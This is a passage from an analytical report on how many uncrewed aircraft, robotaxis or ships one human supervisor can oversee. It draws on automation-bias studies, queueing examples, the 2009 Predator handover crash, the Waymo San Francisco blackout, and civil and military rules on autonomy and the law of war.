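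A good filter can also leave its users less able to manage without it. Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of an organisation that pays for its staff to practise finding errors while an automated checker does most of the checking. With the best checker, the organisation catches 99.3 percent of errors but has no incentive to pay for routine practice. When that checker fails, the staff at first catch only 21.5 percent. With a weaker checker, the organisation catches 86.8 percent in normal times, but its staff catch 75 percent after a failure.

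These percentages come from assumed costs and rates of forgetting, so they are not forecasts for a control centre. Some real evidence from medicine shows the same pattern. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied hospitals that introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of those they later did without it. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' effort may explain part of the fall.

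The model also assumes that the organisation knows when its checker has failed. An undetected failure, such as a filter that starts hiding engine warnings, would be worse, because the operator would keep relying on the filter.

### Showing the software's reasons

Operators might spot a drone's mistakes more easily if they could see why it acted as it did. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested this with five recordings of simulated search missions. Each lasted about 90 seconds and showed one or more drones adapting to events such as mist, with a short or detailed explanation on the screen. Some of the drones made wrong decisions, including one that followed an object it had mistaken for a person. The researchers analysed answers from 78 online workers, who each watched one recording, and seven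 people with drone experience, who watched all five.

Short explanations seemed to work better than detailed ones. When two drones reported events at the same time, 64 percent of the online workers understood both events with short explanations and 48 percent with detailed ones. But each recording had only about 16 viewers, so the difference is two or three people.

Simultaneous events also raised workload. The median rating was 66 or 72.5 out of 100 with one event, and about 85 with two events when one of the drones was wrong. It was only 74 with two events in a recording where both drones reported correctly and viewers could follow the events without switching between the map and the video. The extra work may therefore have come mainly from checking the drones' reports.

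Participants checked the drone's video less when there were two events instead of one. With one event, more than 80 percent looked at the video or wanted to. With two, only about 20 percent looked at both videos. Even with one event, five of the seven experienced participants accepted the drone's identification of the object as a person.

In Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's study, people often believed wrong explanations. The researchers concluded that the explanations made automation bias worse, but every recording included some kind of explanation, so there is no way to tell whether people would have been misled less without them.

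The drones' confidence scores were also unreliable. To avoid overloading viewers, the display left out the detailed explanation when a drone's confidence was high, but in one recording a drone reported mist with high confidence when there was none. A confidence score helps only if it tends to be lower when the software is wrong.

Other displays have done better. Furukawa and Parasuraman tested one that showed the state of an automated process as a visible pattern. People detected more of the automation's errors with it, although they spent less time looking at it. When the display also showed what the automation was trying to do, they predicted its next action better. This kind of display might reduce mode confusion, because a line on the map showing that an aircraft is about to fly home is easier to use than a paragraph explaining why.

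The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* suggests in its headline that an explanation cannot make up for software that is often wrong. Wright, one of the researchers, said the usefulness of such information seemed to depend on the context.

### Sharing out the work as conditions change

With adaptive automation, the software does more or less of the work depending on the situation or how busy the operator is. It might take over route changes when three aircraft need help at once, then hand that task back in a quiet hour so that the operator stays alert and in practice.

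The software first has to recognise that the operator is busy. Dorneich and colleagues used brain-wave sensors to estimate the workload of people who handled messages and did arithmetic while walking a familiar route. The estimates were right about 70 percent of the time. When software used them to tell people what to deal with first, people performed better but temporarily lost track of less important messages.

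At that accuracy, the software would misjudge the operator in three out of ten cases, and it might hand route planning back in the middle of an emergency. Even when the change is well timed, the operator also has to keep track of who is planning the routes. If the software has just stopped and the operator thinks it is still planning them, no one will be. Letting the operator make the switch avoids that surprise, but it adds a task when the operator has the least time for it.

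### Practising the takeover

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift, or giving them a simulator. In a control centre, operators could fly an aircraft by hand on the way to its operating area, when little else is happening. The simulator is better for practising emergencies.

Recent practice seems to matter. In a study of 126 airline pilots, it was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well they flew a difficult approach by hand. According to research reviewed by Gan and Gan, pilots who rely on automation keep their hand-flying skills better than the thinking skills that go with them. Exercises should therefore include diagnosing problems as well as flying the aircraft.

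Some industries already require regular practice. An American airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. If a control centre applied this rule to manual takeovers, an operator qualified on five types would need to practise 15 takeovers every 90 days. At 20 minutes each, that is five hours per operator, or 150 hours of simulator time for a centre with 30 operators. Crews who can fly every type are useful to a centre, but they need more practice to stay qualified.

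The exercises also need surprises. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended exercises with confusing scenarios that crews had not heard about in advance. Instructors can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so they have to teach general ways of investigating a problem as well as set responses. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but by 2017 it had not made the training much longer, according to Hawley.

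Operators need to practise before the software fails, because a centre that waits until then to retrain them will have to manage in the meantime with whatever skill they have left. Gan and Gan give an example in which new training takes four periods to have any effect and people lose a tenth of their skill in each period. To avoid falling below the minimum skill it needs, the organisation must start 37 percent above it.

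## How should the work be shared among operators and sites?

An operator who takes manual control of one aircraft has no attention left for the others. In a centre, a colleague who has time and knows what those aircraft are doing can look after them. The Air Force has not said how it divides the work inside the CMCC, so the evidence comes from queueing calculations, Predator crews, NASA and a robotaxi company.

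### Six aircraft each, or thirty among five

The simplest arrangement gives each operator a fixed set of aircraft. In the earlier queueing example, each aircraft flies alone for 240 seconds on average and then needs 30 seconds of help. If an operator has six aircraft, each one waits about 25 seconds per call. With five such operators and 30 aircraft in total, one operator may have three aircraft calling while another has none.

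In a shared pool, whoever is free takes the next call from any of the 30 aircraft. The average wait drops to about 3.4 seconds, and a quarter of the calls have to wait, compared with about half under fixed assignment. The operators are slightly busier, because an aircraft that gets help sooner also tends to call again sooner.

All this assumes that every operator knows every aircraft. An operator who has supervised the same six aircraft all morning remembers that one has a weak radio and another is waiting for permission to climb, but an operator in the pool may be seeing the aircraft for the first time. If understanding an unfamiliar aircraft's situation adds 15 seconds, each call takes 45 seconds and the average wait returns to about 22 seconds.

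| Five operators, 30 aircraft | Average wait | Wait plus help | Operators busy | Aircraft flying acceptably, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six aircraft each | 25 s | 55 s | 61% | 24.4 |
| Shared pool, all aircraft familiar | 3.4 s | 33 s | 66% | 26.3 |
| Shared pool, 15 s to catch up | 22 s | 67 s | 88% | 23.5 |

The pool's wait of 22 seconds is still slightly shorter than 25, but pooling is now worse overall because each aircraft also spends longer getting help. The two arrangements break even when catching up takes about ten seconds. A centre with one type of aircraft on similar missions might stay below that. This would be harder with several types on separate missions, which the CMCC may have.

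Smaller pools avoid part of the problem. Two operators who share 12 aircraft cut the average wait from 25 seconds to 12, and each must keep track of 12 aircraft instead of 30. Operators could also keep their own six aircraft and answer a neighbour's call only when the neighbour is busy, so only those calls take the extra 15 seconds.

Pooling does not shorten the wait in the worst case. If all 30 aircraft need help at the same moment, five operators take three minutes to help them all, and the last aircraft waits 150 seconds for an operator. The wait is the same for the last of six aircraft assigned to a single operator. Pooling shortens waits by letting free operators help busy ones, but no operator is free in a general emergency.

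### Sharing the pilot but not the camera

A centre can also divide the work by function, with some people responsible for flying, some for sensors and some for anything the automation cannot handle.

Sharing an operator among aircraft makes most sense when the work comes in bursts. The pilot of an aircraft circling on autopilot has minutes to spare for another aircraft. A sensor operator following a lorry through a town could lose it by looking away to help with a second camera. So a centre might give four aircraft one pilot and four sensor operators. The drawback is that a change of plan may now require a sensor operator to talk to a pilot who is also talking to three other sensor operators.

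Exceptions are rarer but take longer. Suppose each of the 30 aircraft has a ten-minute emergency once every 20 hours. A specialist who handled all of them would be busy for 15 minutes in every hour, and the five ordinary operators would never have to leave five aircraft unattended to deal with a sixth. About one emergency in four would begin while the specialist was handling another, so the centre would still need a second person to step in.

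NASA has adopted a version of this idea. It leads the m:N Working Group, in which government, industry and university experts study m:N operations. At the group's July 2025 meeting, NASA engineer Mike Politowicz presented a plan for flying several small aircraft from a control room at the Langley Research Center in Virginia. According to the group's *Meeting Summary* (2025), operators would hand an "unhealthy" aircraft to one person who could concentrate on it. The control room has separate workstations for the vehicle operator, the manager of the take-off and landing site, a range safety officer and a test director. These are roles for a research site, and an operational centre would probably need others.

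When an operator hands over the unhealthy aircraft, the person taking over lacks the first operator's knowledge of what led up to the trouble. The operator could instead keep that aircraft and hand over the five healthy ones. That takes five handovers instead of one, but an aircraft that is flying normally needs little explanation. At 15 seconds each, the five would take 75 seconds. Moving the healthy aircraft seems better when the fault is confusing and colleagues can take on more aircraft. Moving the unhealthy one is better when the fault is easy to describe or needs a specialist.

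The group had not settled how to design crews, and at the same meeting it made this one of three new topics, along with the design of m:N systems and ways of testing them. Julie Adams, who led the Wing and OFFSET studies, told the meeting that the need to communicate had affected performance and workload more than the number of aircraft had. If that holds for a control centre, a dozen extra conversations an hour may cancel the benefit of needing one fewer operator.

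### Thirteen minutes after a changeover

All these arrangements depend on handovers. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation* describes in detail a failed handover involving a Predator that crashed in Afghanistan on 3 October 2009.

A crew in California was flying the aircraft when it received a top-priority order. American and Afghan troops were under attack at two outposts in high mountains, about 90 minutes' flight away. Thunderstorms forced the crew to take a detour. On the way, a second crew came on shift, listened to the changeover briefing and took control.

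The aircraft was at about 4,600 metres, below the area's minimum safe altitude of about 6,100 metres. The outgoing pilot was worried about the rising ground, but either the warning was unclear or the new pilot did not take it in. The outgoing sensor operator remembered warning the new one several times and getting a nod and a raised hand in reply. The new sensor operator remembered passing on the first warning immediately. For 13 minutes the new crew read messages, studied the weather and planned how to help the troops. The pilot began to turn away from the mountain about 30 seconds before impact. Nobody was hurt, but the Air Force lost a $3.8 million aircraft, which left the troops without its support.

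The investigating board blamed pilot error, mainly because the new pilot's attention was fixed on other things. That finding is fair but incomplete. Both crews had followed their squadron's changeover procedures. The new pilot had only 147 hours on the Predator and usually spent the first 15 to 30 minutes of a shift getting familiar with the mission, and the crash happened within that period. The old crew had stayed in the control station to watch, though it was no longer responsible for the aircraft.

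Taking over a whole mission, which takes 15 to 30 minutes, is a bigger job than answering one call from a pool. Even so, the 15 seconds in the queueing example looks optimistic for an aircraft in a complicated situation.

### What has to change hands

For a safe handover, the receiving operator needs a working link and proof that the aircraft responds to it, and both operators must know exactly when responsibility passes. Otherwise both may send orders, or neither may. Chris Lyman, who leads the US Army's research on autonomy and teaming for aviation, told the m:N Working Group that the Army also has to verify that the person asking for an aircraft is entitled to control it and that nobody has tampered with the system. It has to do this while enemies jam its radios, and with soldiers who are in different places, use different displays and may have other jobs.

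When one operator hands an aircraft to another, software can instantly copy the aircraft's state to the new screen: its position, height, fuel and faults, which autopilot modes are on, and what it will do if it loses its link. The operators also have to transfer the task, including who asked for it, how urgent it is and what the aircraft has permission to do.

Software is worst at passing on unfinished tasks and concerns. In the 2009 case, the first pilot had asked air traffic control for permission to climb and received no answer. Even the requested height, about 4,900 metres, was too low to clear the mountains. A display of the aircraft's current state would have shown a normal flight at a steady height. The new pilot needed to hear something like "we are 1,500 metres too low for the ground ahead, and nobody has answered our request to climb".

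Repeating the important points back would help, because a nod can mean that the listener heard them or only that the listener wants to be left alone. A centre could also replace the pilot and the sensor operator half an hour apart, so that someone at the console always knows the recent history. Both take time, which a crew supporting troops under fire may be reluctant to spend.

Handovers are also frequent. An Air Force thesis from 2011, described below, treated 2.5 to 3 hours as a normal stint for a Predator pilot. At that rate, a 22-hour flight needs seven or eight changes of pilot, including those between the launch and mission crews. If one pilot has four aircraft, each change hands over all four. A new pilot who needed 15 minutes to get to know each aircraft would spend an hour doing so, at least a third of the stint.

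### Five consoles, sixty people

A ratio of five operators to 30 aircraft describes staffing at one moment. If each operator gets ten minutes off in every hour, six people must be on duty to staff five consoles. Keeping one more in reserve for emergencies makes seven. If the outgoing and incoming operators also overlap for half an hour in each three-hour stint, the five consoles need nearly one extra person on average.

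The Reaper force planned for ten pilots per seat. At that ratio, keeping seven people on duty requires a roster of 70, or more than two operators for each of the 30 aircraft. The ratio may already allow for breaks, in which case five consoles and one reserve operator would require a roster of 60. Either way, the roster is at least twelve times the number of people at the consoles.

Reserves are tempting to cut because they look idle most of the time. In a pool, the reserve is everyone's spare time, so a manager who removes one of the five operators because they are busy only 66 percent of the time also removes much of the slack for an emergency. Air Force guidance warns that "low crew ratios diminish combat capability and cause flight safety to suffer", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

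### One pilot for four Predators

The Air Force's Multi-Aircraft Control system, or MAC, let one pilot handle up to four Predators from a single ground control station. Testers flew two aircraft at a time over Nevada for two days, then four at a time for two more. Lieutenant Colonel Steven Tanner of the test unit reported that the pilots were impressed (the U.S. Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties*).

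MAC entered service in March 2006 and flew its first mission over Iraq (Dumboski, 2006, *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system*). The plan was for the pilot to attack a target with one aircraft while the other three stayed near stationary targets. Each aircraft kept its own sensor operator.

The system never became the normal way to fly. The Air Force had a single such console at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada when Lieutenant General Donald Hoffman described it to an industry audience, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Hoffman thought that sensor operators could often watch a site by themselves and call in a pilot for an airstrike. In May 2009 General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force's chief of staff, said that the service still flew one Predator with one crew from one station. He called this "a very Neanderthal way of operating" (SatNews, 2009). Two years later,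 Air Force researchers treated MAC as a future concept.

In *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control* (2011), McGrogan and Schneider first estimated how many pilots the Air Force would save if workload set no limit. Assigning two aircraft to each pilot would reduce the number of pilots by 45 percent, three by 60 percent and four by 67 percent, so most of the savings would come from adding the second aircraft.

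Then they modelled the pilot's workload with IMPRINT Pro, the program that ASSURE later used, and checked the model with Predator pilots. With one or two aircraft on quiet missions, the simulated pilot's workload was low and never reached overload. With four, the pilot was overloaded 21 percent of the time even on quiet missions. When the missions became eventful, the workload regularly exceeded 100, on a scale where 60 marked overload. The exact figures are somewhat doubtful, because the same program later greatly overestimated the workload of Wing's delivery pilots. But a Predator pilot had much more to do for each aircraft than a Wing pilot did, including a lot of talking on the radio.

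The total saving in crew was also smaller than it looks. Four separate Predators need four pilots, four sensor operators and four mission coordinators at any moment, or 12 people. With MAC they need nine, a saving of 25 percent. A prototype station had a second pilot's seat so that an on-call pilot could take over one or more aircraft when things got busy. If someone must be available for that seat, the crew is ten and the saving is 17 percent.

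The Air Force does not appear to have explained publicly why it gave up MAC. One likely reason is that the aircraft were busy too often. MAC could handle only one busy aircraft out of four at a time. If each aircraft is busy 20 percent of the time, independently of the others, two or more are busy at once 18 percent of the time. If each is busy 40 percent of the time, that rises to 52 percent. Predators increasingly carried out strikes and supported troops in combat, which would have kept each aircraft busy more of the time.

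A later Reaper system, MMC, deals with this by letting one pilot fly several aircraft and pass one to a dedicated ground control station when its mission becomes demanding. UAS Vision published a promotional account of its demonstration flights. The system still needs a spare station and crew, and that crew would take over the aircraft when its situation was changing fastest.

### San Francisco in the dark

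Waymo's robotaxis are a useful test of what happens when many vehicles request help at once. The cars drive themselves, but when one is uncertain it can send a question to a remote agent, who advises but does not steer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent.

Waymo's agents divide the work by place and function. About half are in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, and a specially trained team in the United States responds to collisions, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). In a letter quoted by Futurism, Waymo described its four sites as "geographically redundant", which suggests that the others could keep working if one closed.

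On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the requests came in a burst, and the agents fell behind. Cars waiting for an answer stood still and added to the traffic jams.

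According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator, the first traffic lights failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable problems for several hours. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of those stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of the stops, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it after the rest.

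KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the city's transport planning agency, SFCTA (2026), both reported more than 1,500 stranded cars. That figure seems to be the number of stops, mistaken for the number of cars, since only 829 cars were in the area.

City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one waited 53 minutes for an answer, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. SFCTA reported that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires. Hotline staff were separate from the agents who advised the cars, but the same event overloaded both groups, so dividing staff by function gave the company little protection.

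Extra agents would have been only a limited help. Suppose all 829 cars had asked at once, 70 agents had been free, and each answer had taken 30 seconds. The last car would have waited five and a half minutes for an agent. To cut that wait to 30 seconds, Waymo would have needed about 415 agents, nearly six times as many, and most of them would have had nothing to do on a normal day.

The distance to the Philippines probably didn't cause the wait of several minutes either. Messages between the cars and the overseas agents take about 250 milliseconds each way, only a tenth of a second longer than the 150 for agents in the United States, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

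Waymo's main remedies were a way to mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there request confirmation less often, and an alert that warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. It also told city officials that it had improved its staffing for major incidents. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The timing supports his view, since traffic lights had been failing for five hours before the backlog began. But the rule that made the cars request confirmation was part of their design, and it had worked well in smaller power cuts with fewer cars.

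The order in which agents answered requests may also have mattered. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Freeing the second car in a line achieves nothing until someone frees the first. A pool of agents that treats each request as a separate problem can miss this, so someone has to look at the street as a whole.

Waymo's ratio of one to 43 is hard to apply elsewhere. All seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to reveal how often their remote staff step in. A robotaxi can stop in the road while it waits, which is a nuisance, but most aircraft have to keep flying and burning fuel.

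### The cockpit, the ship and the distant centre

Several crews in one building can share spare operators, analysts, maintenance staff and data, and can ask each other questions in person. But waiting times give little reason to put everybody in one place. If ten operators in one centre share 60 familiar aircraft, the average wait per call is about one second. If they are split between two centres, each with five operators and 30 aircraft, it is 3.4 seconds.

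A distant centre also leaves many people near the fighting, because the aircraft need staff where they take off and land. The Mitchell Institute (2021), an airpower research group, listed the staff for one Predator or Reaper patrol as 54 people at mission control, 61 at the launch and recovery site, and 95 who process and analyse sensor data.

The choice between controlling drones from nearby and from a distance matters most for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the uncrewed jets meant to accompany crewed fighters. *Cockpit or Command Center?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, compares control from the fighter with control from the ground. It describes a trade-off between reacting quickly and concentrating forces where they matter most. A pilot in the fight sees a threat first and can order a drone to respond at once, while a command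 centre has a wider view.

In one of its examples, F-35s and their drones are searching for enemy fighters when a command post learns that other fighters are about to attack a valuable aircraft, such as a tanker or radar plane, hundreds of miles away. The centre can send the drones to defend that aircraft if it can control them, and the F-35s carry on with less protection. If only the F-35 pilots can control the drones, somebody has to reach those pilots, explain the situation and persuade them to give up their escorts.

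In a 2025 test flight, an F-22 pilot controlled an uncrewed MQ-20 Avenger from the cockpit. The flight did not establish how many uncrewed aircraft a pilot could direct while under attack. CSIS warned that drones unable to adapt by themselves would give pilots more information than they could process. If an enemy shot down the fighter, someone else would have to take over its drones without a briefing.

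Control from a ship falls between the two. The US Navy's new carrier stations put operators close to the aircraft they will launch and recover, and a ship is harder to find than a building. But a ship has limited room for spare crews, and its radio signals can help an enemy locate it.

The division of work may also change during a flight. A centre could plan the mission and send the drones out, a fighter pilot could direct them for twenty minutes of combat, and the centre could then bring them home. CSIS recommended flexible networks that would allow this, but it based its argument on imagined campaigns rather than trials. The handover to the pilot would come just before combat, when the pilot had the least time to listen.

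### When a centre is gone

For more than two decades, the US air operations centre in Qatar ran American air campaigns in the Middle East. Several Iranian missiles hit the centre and left it unusable in the early weeks of the war that began on 28 February 2026. The building was empty because the US military had expected the attack and moved its staff out. It had directed the campaign from Shaw Air Force Base in South Carolina from the start. Gordon reported that the missile attacks did not interfere with the air campaign, and that the damage raised the question of whether to rebuild the centre.

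The case is good evidence for using a distant site, and even better evidence for having a second one. The campaign continued because another centre was already running it, so nobody had to take over hundreds of missions in the minutes after a missile struck. South Carolina was also beyond the reach of Iran's missiles. A stronger enemy might be able to attack a base in the United States, or cut it off by jamming satellites, damaging cables or breaking into its computers.

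A backup site needs spare people as well as spare consoles. Suppose two centres each have five operators and 30 aircraft, and one centre fails. The other centre's five operators then have 60 aircraft, and the average wait rises from 3.4 seconds to about 90. If each call also takes them 15 extra seconds to understand, the average wait exceeds four minutes. The Air Force already has two interchangeable battle management squadrons, at Beale and in Georgia, but it has not said whether either could immediately take on all of the other's work.

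Two centres can also fail together if they depend on the same satellite, software or power supply. Waymo experienced this on a small scale in San Francisco. At about 3 pm, two hours before the requests surged, it began to call cars back because its own facilities in the city had lost power.

Distributing stations across several sites reduces the damage from any single attack. If 60 aircraft are split evenly among six sites, losing one site leaves ten aircraft without an operator, compared with 30 if there were two sites and all 60 if there were only one. But each site has a smaller pool of operators, with less slack and fewer specialists. There are also more links to protect and more handovers between operators who don't know each other.

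The surviving operators would gain most from aircraft that can fly unsupervised for a while. If the 30 aircraft from the lost centre fly to safe areas and circle there, the other centre can keep supervising its own aircraft and take over the others one at a time. Several robotaxi companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to pull over if they cannot reach a remote agent in time. Grosvenor and colleagues note that some trials of DARPA's CODE software took place without communications or GPS.

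Even simple instructions for a lost link have to suit the aircraft's current location, and someone has to keep them up to date. Both crews of the Predator that crashed in 2009 had updated or reviewed its lost-link plan during the flight, but each time they left the altitude at about 2,700 metres, in mountains twice as high.

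## What do law and policy require of a person who supervises many systems?

Someone is responsible for an uncrewed aircraft even while it circles with no radio link, and one person may be responsible for several at once. Few laws specify how many. Civil regulators more often require an organisation to show that its arrangement is safe, and US military policy lets commanders decide the number. The civil rules do not apply to the CMCC, but they cover the same problem in more detail than the military policy does.

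### One pilot, one drone

The clearest limit applies to small civil drones in the United States. Section 107.35 of the federal aviation regulations, *Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*, prohibits anyone from flying, commanding or acting as visual observer for more than one drone at a time. Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of Multiple Small Unmanned Aircraft* quotes FAA guidance that using automation does not allow a person to operate several drones at once.

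An operator can apply for a waiver. Rupprecht Law's *Sample 107.35 Waiver Application* reproduces an example written by the FAA, in which an imaginary applicant must explain why flying four drones of the same model would be safe. The firm's lawyer, who has obtained waivers for light shows and crop dusting, warns that the sample addresses only the hazards of its own scenario. In a light show, every drone follows one rehearsed plan, so a waiver for such a show would be poor evidence that the same person could manage four drones on separate missions.

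A fixed limit is easy to enforce, but this one doesn't account for how much work each drone needs. It is far stricter than the Wing trial suggests is necessary for automated deliveries.

### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that most commercial drones must also stay within sight of the pilot or an observer unless the FAA grants an individual waiver. A proposed set of rules, Part 108, would allow routine flights beyond that range. *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), from the law firm DLA Piper, calls the proposal "performance-based". Such rules generally set the result an operator must achieve and leave the method open.

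The FAA published the proposal in August 2025 and had 16 months to issue a final rule. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, reports that the agency sent its final version to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026 without making the contents public. The review was still unfinished when the deadline passed on 7 December, Ryan (2026) reported the next day in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Until the text is published, nobody outside the government can tell whether it limits the number of drones per person.

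One part of the proposal could change a supervisor's work regardless of the ratio of drones to supervisors. Crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones in some circumstances, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026). This may not relieve supervisors of watching for crewed aircraft, which took up most of the display time of Wing's pilots, because an aircraft that broadcasts nothing may not appear on the supervisor's map, and its pilot may not spot a small drone in time to avoid it. The FAA reopened public comments on this part in January 2026. GAO later found gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

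### Ships without crews

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has addressed the running of a control centre in much more detail. In May 2026 it adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). The code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), and excludes warships. It has been available for voluntary use since 1 July 2026. A binding version should take effect in 2032, according to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026).

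The code sets no maximum number of ships per operator. Instead, a national authority approves a particular arrangement of ships, software and people. Each ship needs a document that lists its minimum staff, on board or ashore. A centre that runs several ships also needs a master plan for sharing out the watches, and every authority that issued one of the documents must approve the plan. A centre with six ships registered in three countries would need six documents and a plan approved by three authorities. If a centre's operators are approved for one ship and it adds a second, the authority may have to review the assumptions behind the original approval.

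The applicant has to describe how people and software divide the tasks, in enough detail for the authority to evaluate the operators' workload. Staffing also has to cover breakdowns and emergencies, so an applicant could not justify a ratio just by showing that operators are idle for most of an average day.

Every ship must have one human master at any given time, who may be ashore. Britain's guidance on remotely operated vessels, *MGN 703*, likewise allows only one master at a time. The IMO's code does not forbid one person from being master of several ships, but its other provisions make that difficult. Suppose a fire breaks out on one of a master's four ships. Under the code, the master and other dedicated staff should be able to take control of that ship until the emergency is over. Somebody else then has to take the other three, and a new master should be fully familiar with a ship before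 accepting responsibility for it. If one person takes over all three in turn and needs 15 minutes to become familiar with each, the last ship will wait 45 minutes for its new master.

A centre could solve this with a standby master who already knows the ships. The ships could also go unsupervised for a while, since the code requires each to have a "fallback state", a safe condition planned in advance for when it can no longer operate within its limits.

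Some of the code's requirements would have helped in other industries. For example, the code requires an alarm when an abnormal condition affects more than one ship, whereas Waymo added a comparable alert only after the San Francisco power cut. The code's weakness is that it relies on words such as "sufficient" and "ample", which two authorities could apply honestly and still approve different numbers of identical ships.

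### What does the Pentagon require?

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Designers must ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive sets no operator-to-vehicle ratio or minimum decision time. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

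An autonomous weapon, in the 2012 definition quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, can select and attack targets by itself once activated. The current version keeps the substance of this definition. If an operator can step in and stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, the weapon is still autonomous but is called "operator-supervised". Patriot in automatic mode is an example. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse these terms.

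The labels matter because autonomous weapons, unlike semi-autonomous ones, generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before they enter service. The directive also exempts some operator-supervised weapons that defend people or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. An uncrewed aircraft that hunted for enemy lorries and attacked them unless someone objected would probably need approval.

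The directive also requires that operators have controls they can readily understand, with clear information about what the weapon is doing. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. The directive lets the commander choose these limits.

The policy is under revision. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. The deadline was 3 September, but as of early December the 2023 version still appeared to be the latest one publicly available.

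Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, 2026), but the panel's vote does not make them law.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the existing policy has been. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has revealed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. Depending on the case, "appropriate" judgement could mean ten minutes of study or a glance.

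CSIS proposes treating a whole kill chain as a weapon system. Software that matches targets with aircraft might then need the same scrutiny as a missile, even though it fires nothing itself. This could matter for a place like the CMCC. The Air Force has not said whether anyone there approves attacks by uncrewed aircraft, or how it applies the directive at the center.

### What does the supervisor have to judge?

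The law of war puts three main duties on people who plan or decide on an attack. Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution means doing everything feasible to check the target and reduce civilian harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive.

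A lorry parked outside a block of flats could raise all three. The operator has to establish that it carries rockets and not vegetables. If it does, someone must weigh the value of destroying it against the danger to the people in the flats. The lorry may drive into open country in an hour, so waiting might achieve the same result with much less risk.

What counts as "feasible" depends on the circumstances, and soldiers under fire cannot investigate for an hour. But a shortage of time is a weaker excuse when the commander caused it by giving one operator too many aircraft. The number of vehicles per person can therefore affect whether an attack is lawful, even though it appears in no rule of war.

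### Thirty seconds per target

If an operator supervises ten aircraft and each proposes a target every five minutes, the operator receives 120 proposals an hour. That leaves at most 30 seconds for each, even if the operator does nothing else. Keeping utilisation to 70 percent reduces this to 21 seconds. If the operator needs 15 seconds to work out what the aircraft has been watching, six seconds remain for the decision.

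In 30 seconds the operator can look at a picture, check that the position lies inside the permitted area and compare it with a list of hospitals and other protected sites. That may be enough for a tank in an empty desert, but not to tell who is inside a house or whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a farmer guarding his animals. Software can estimate civilian harm, but the operator has little time to do more than accept the estimate, which makes automation bias more likely.

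Even good software would make many mistakes if it proposed 120 attacks an hour. If 95 percent of the proposals are correct, six an hour are wrong, and an operator who catches half of those still lets three mistaken attacks go ahead.

Suppose the operator wants two minutes to study a target that looks doubtful. Under management by consent, the other proposals wait. Some targets may escape, and the operator may feel pressure to hurry, but the delay does not cause an attack.

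Under management by exception with a 30-second veto period, the operator has to veto the doubtful attack to gain time to examine it. If other proposals keep arriving every 30 seconds, three attacks go ahead unexamined during the two minutes this takes. Attacks also go ahead unexamined if the operator is answering the radio or the screen has frozen.

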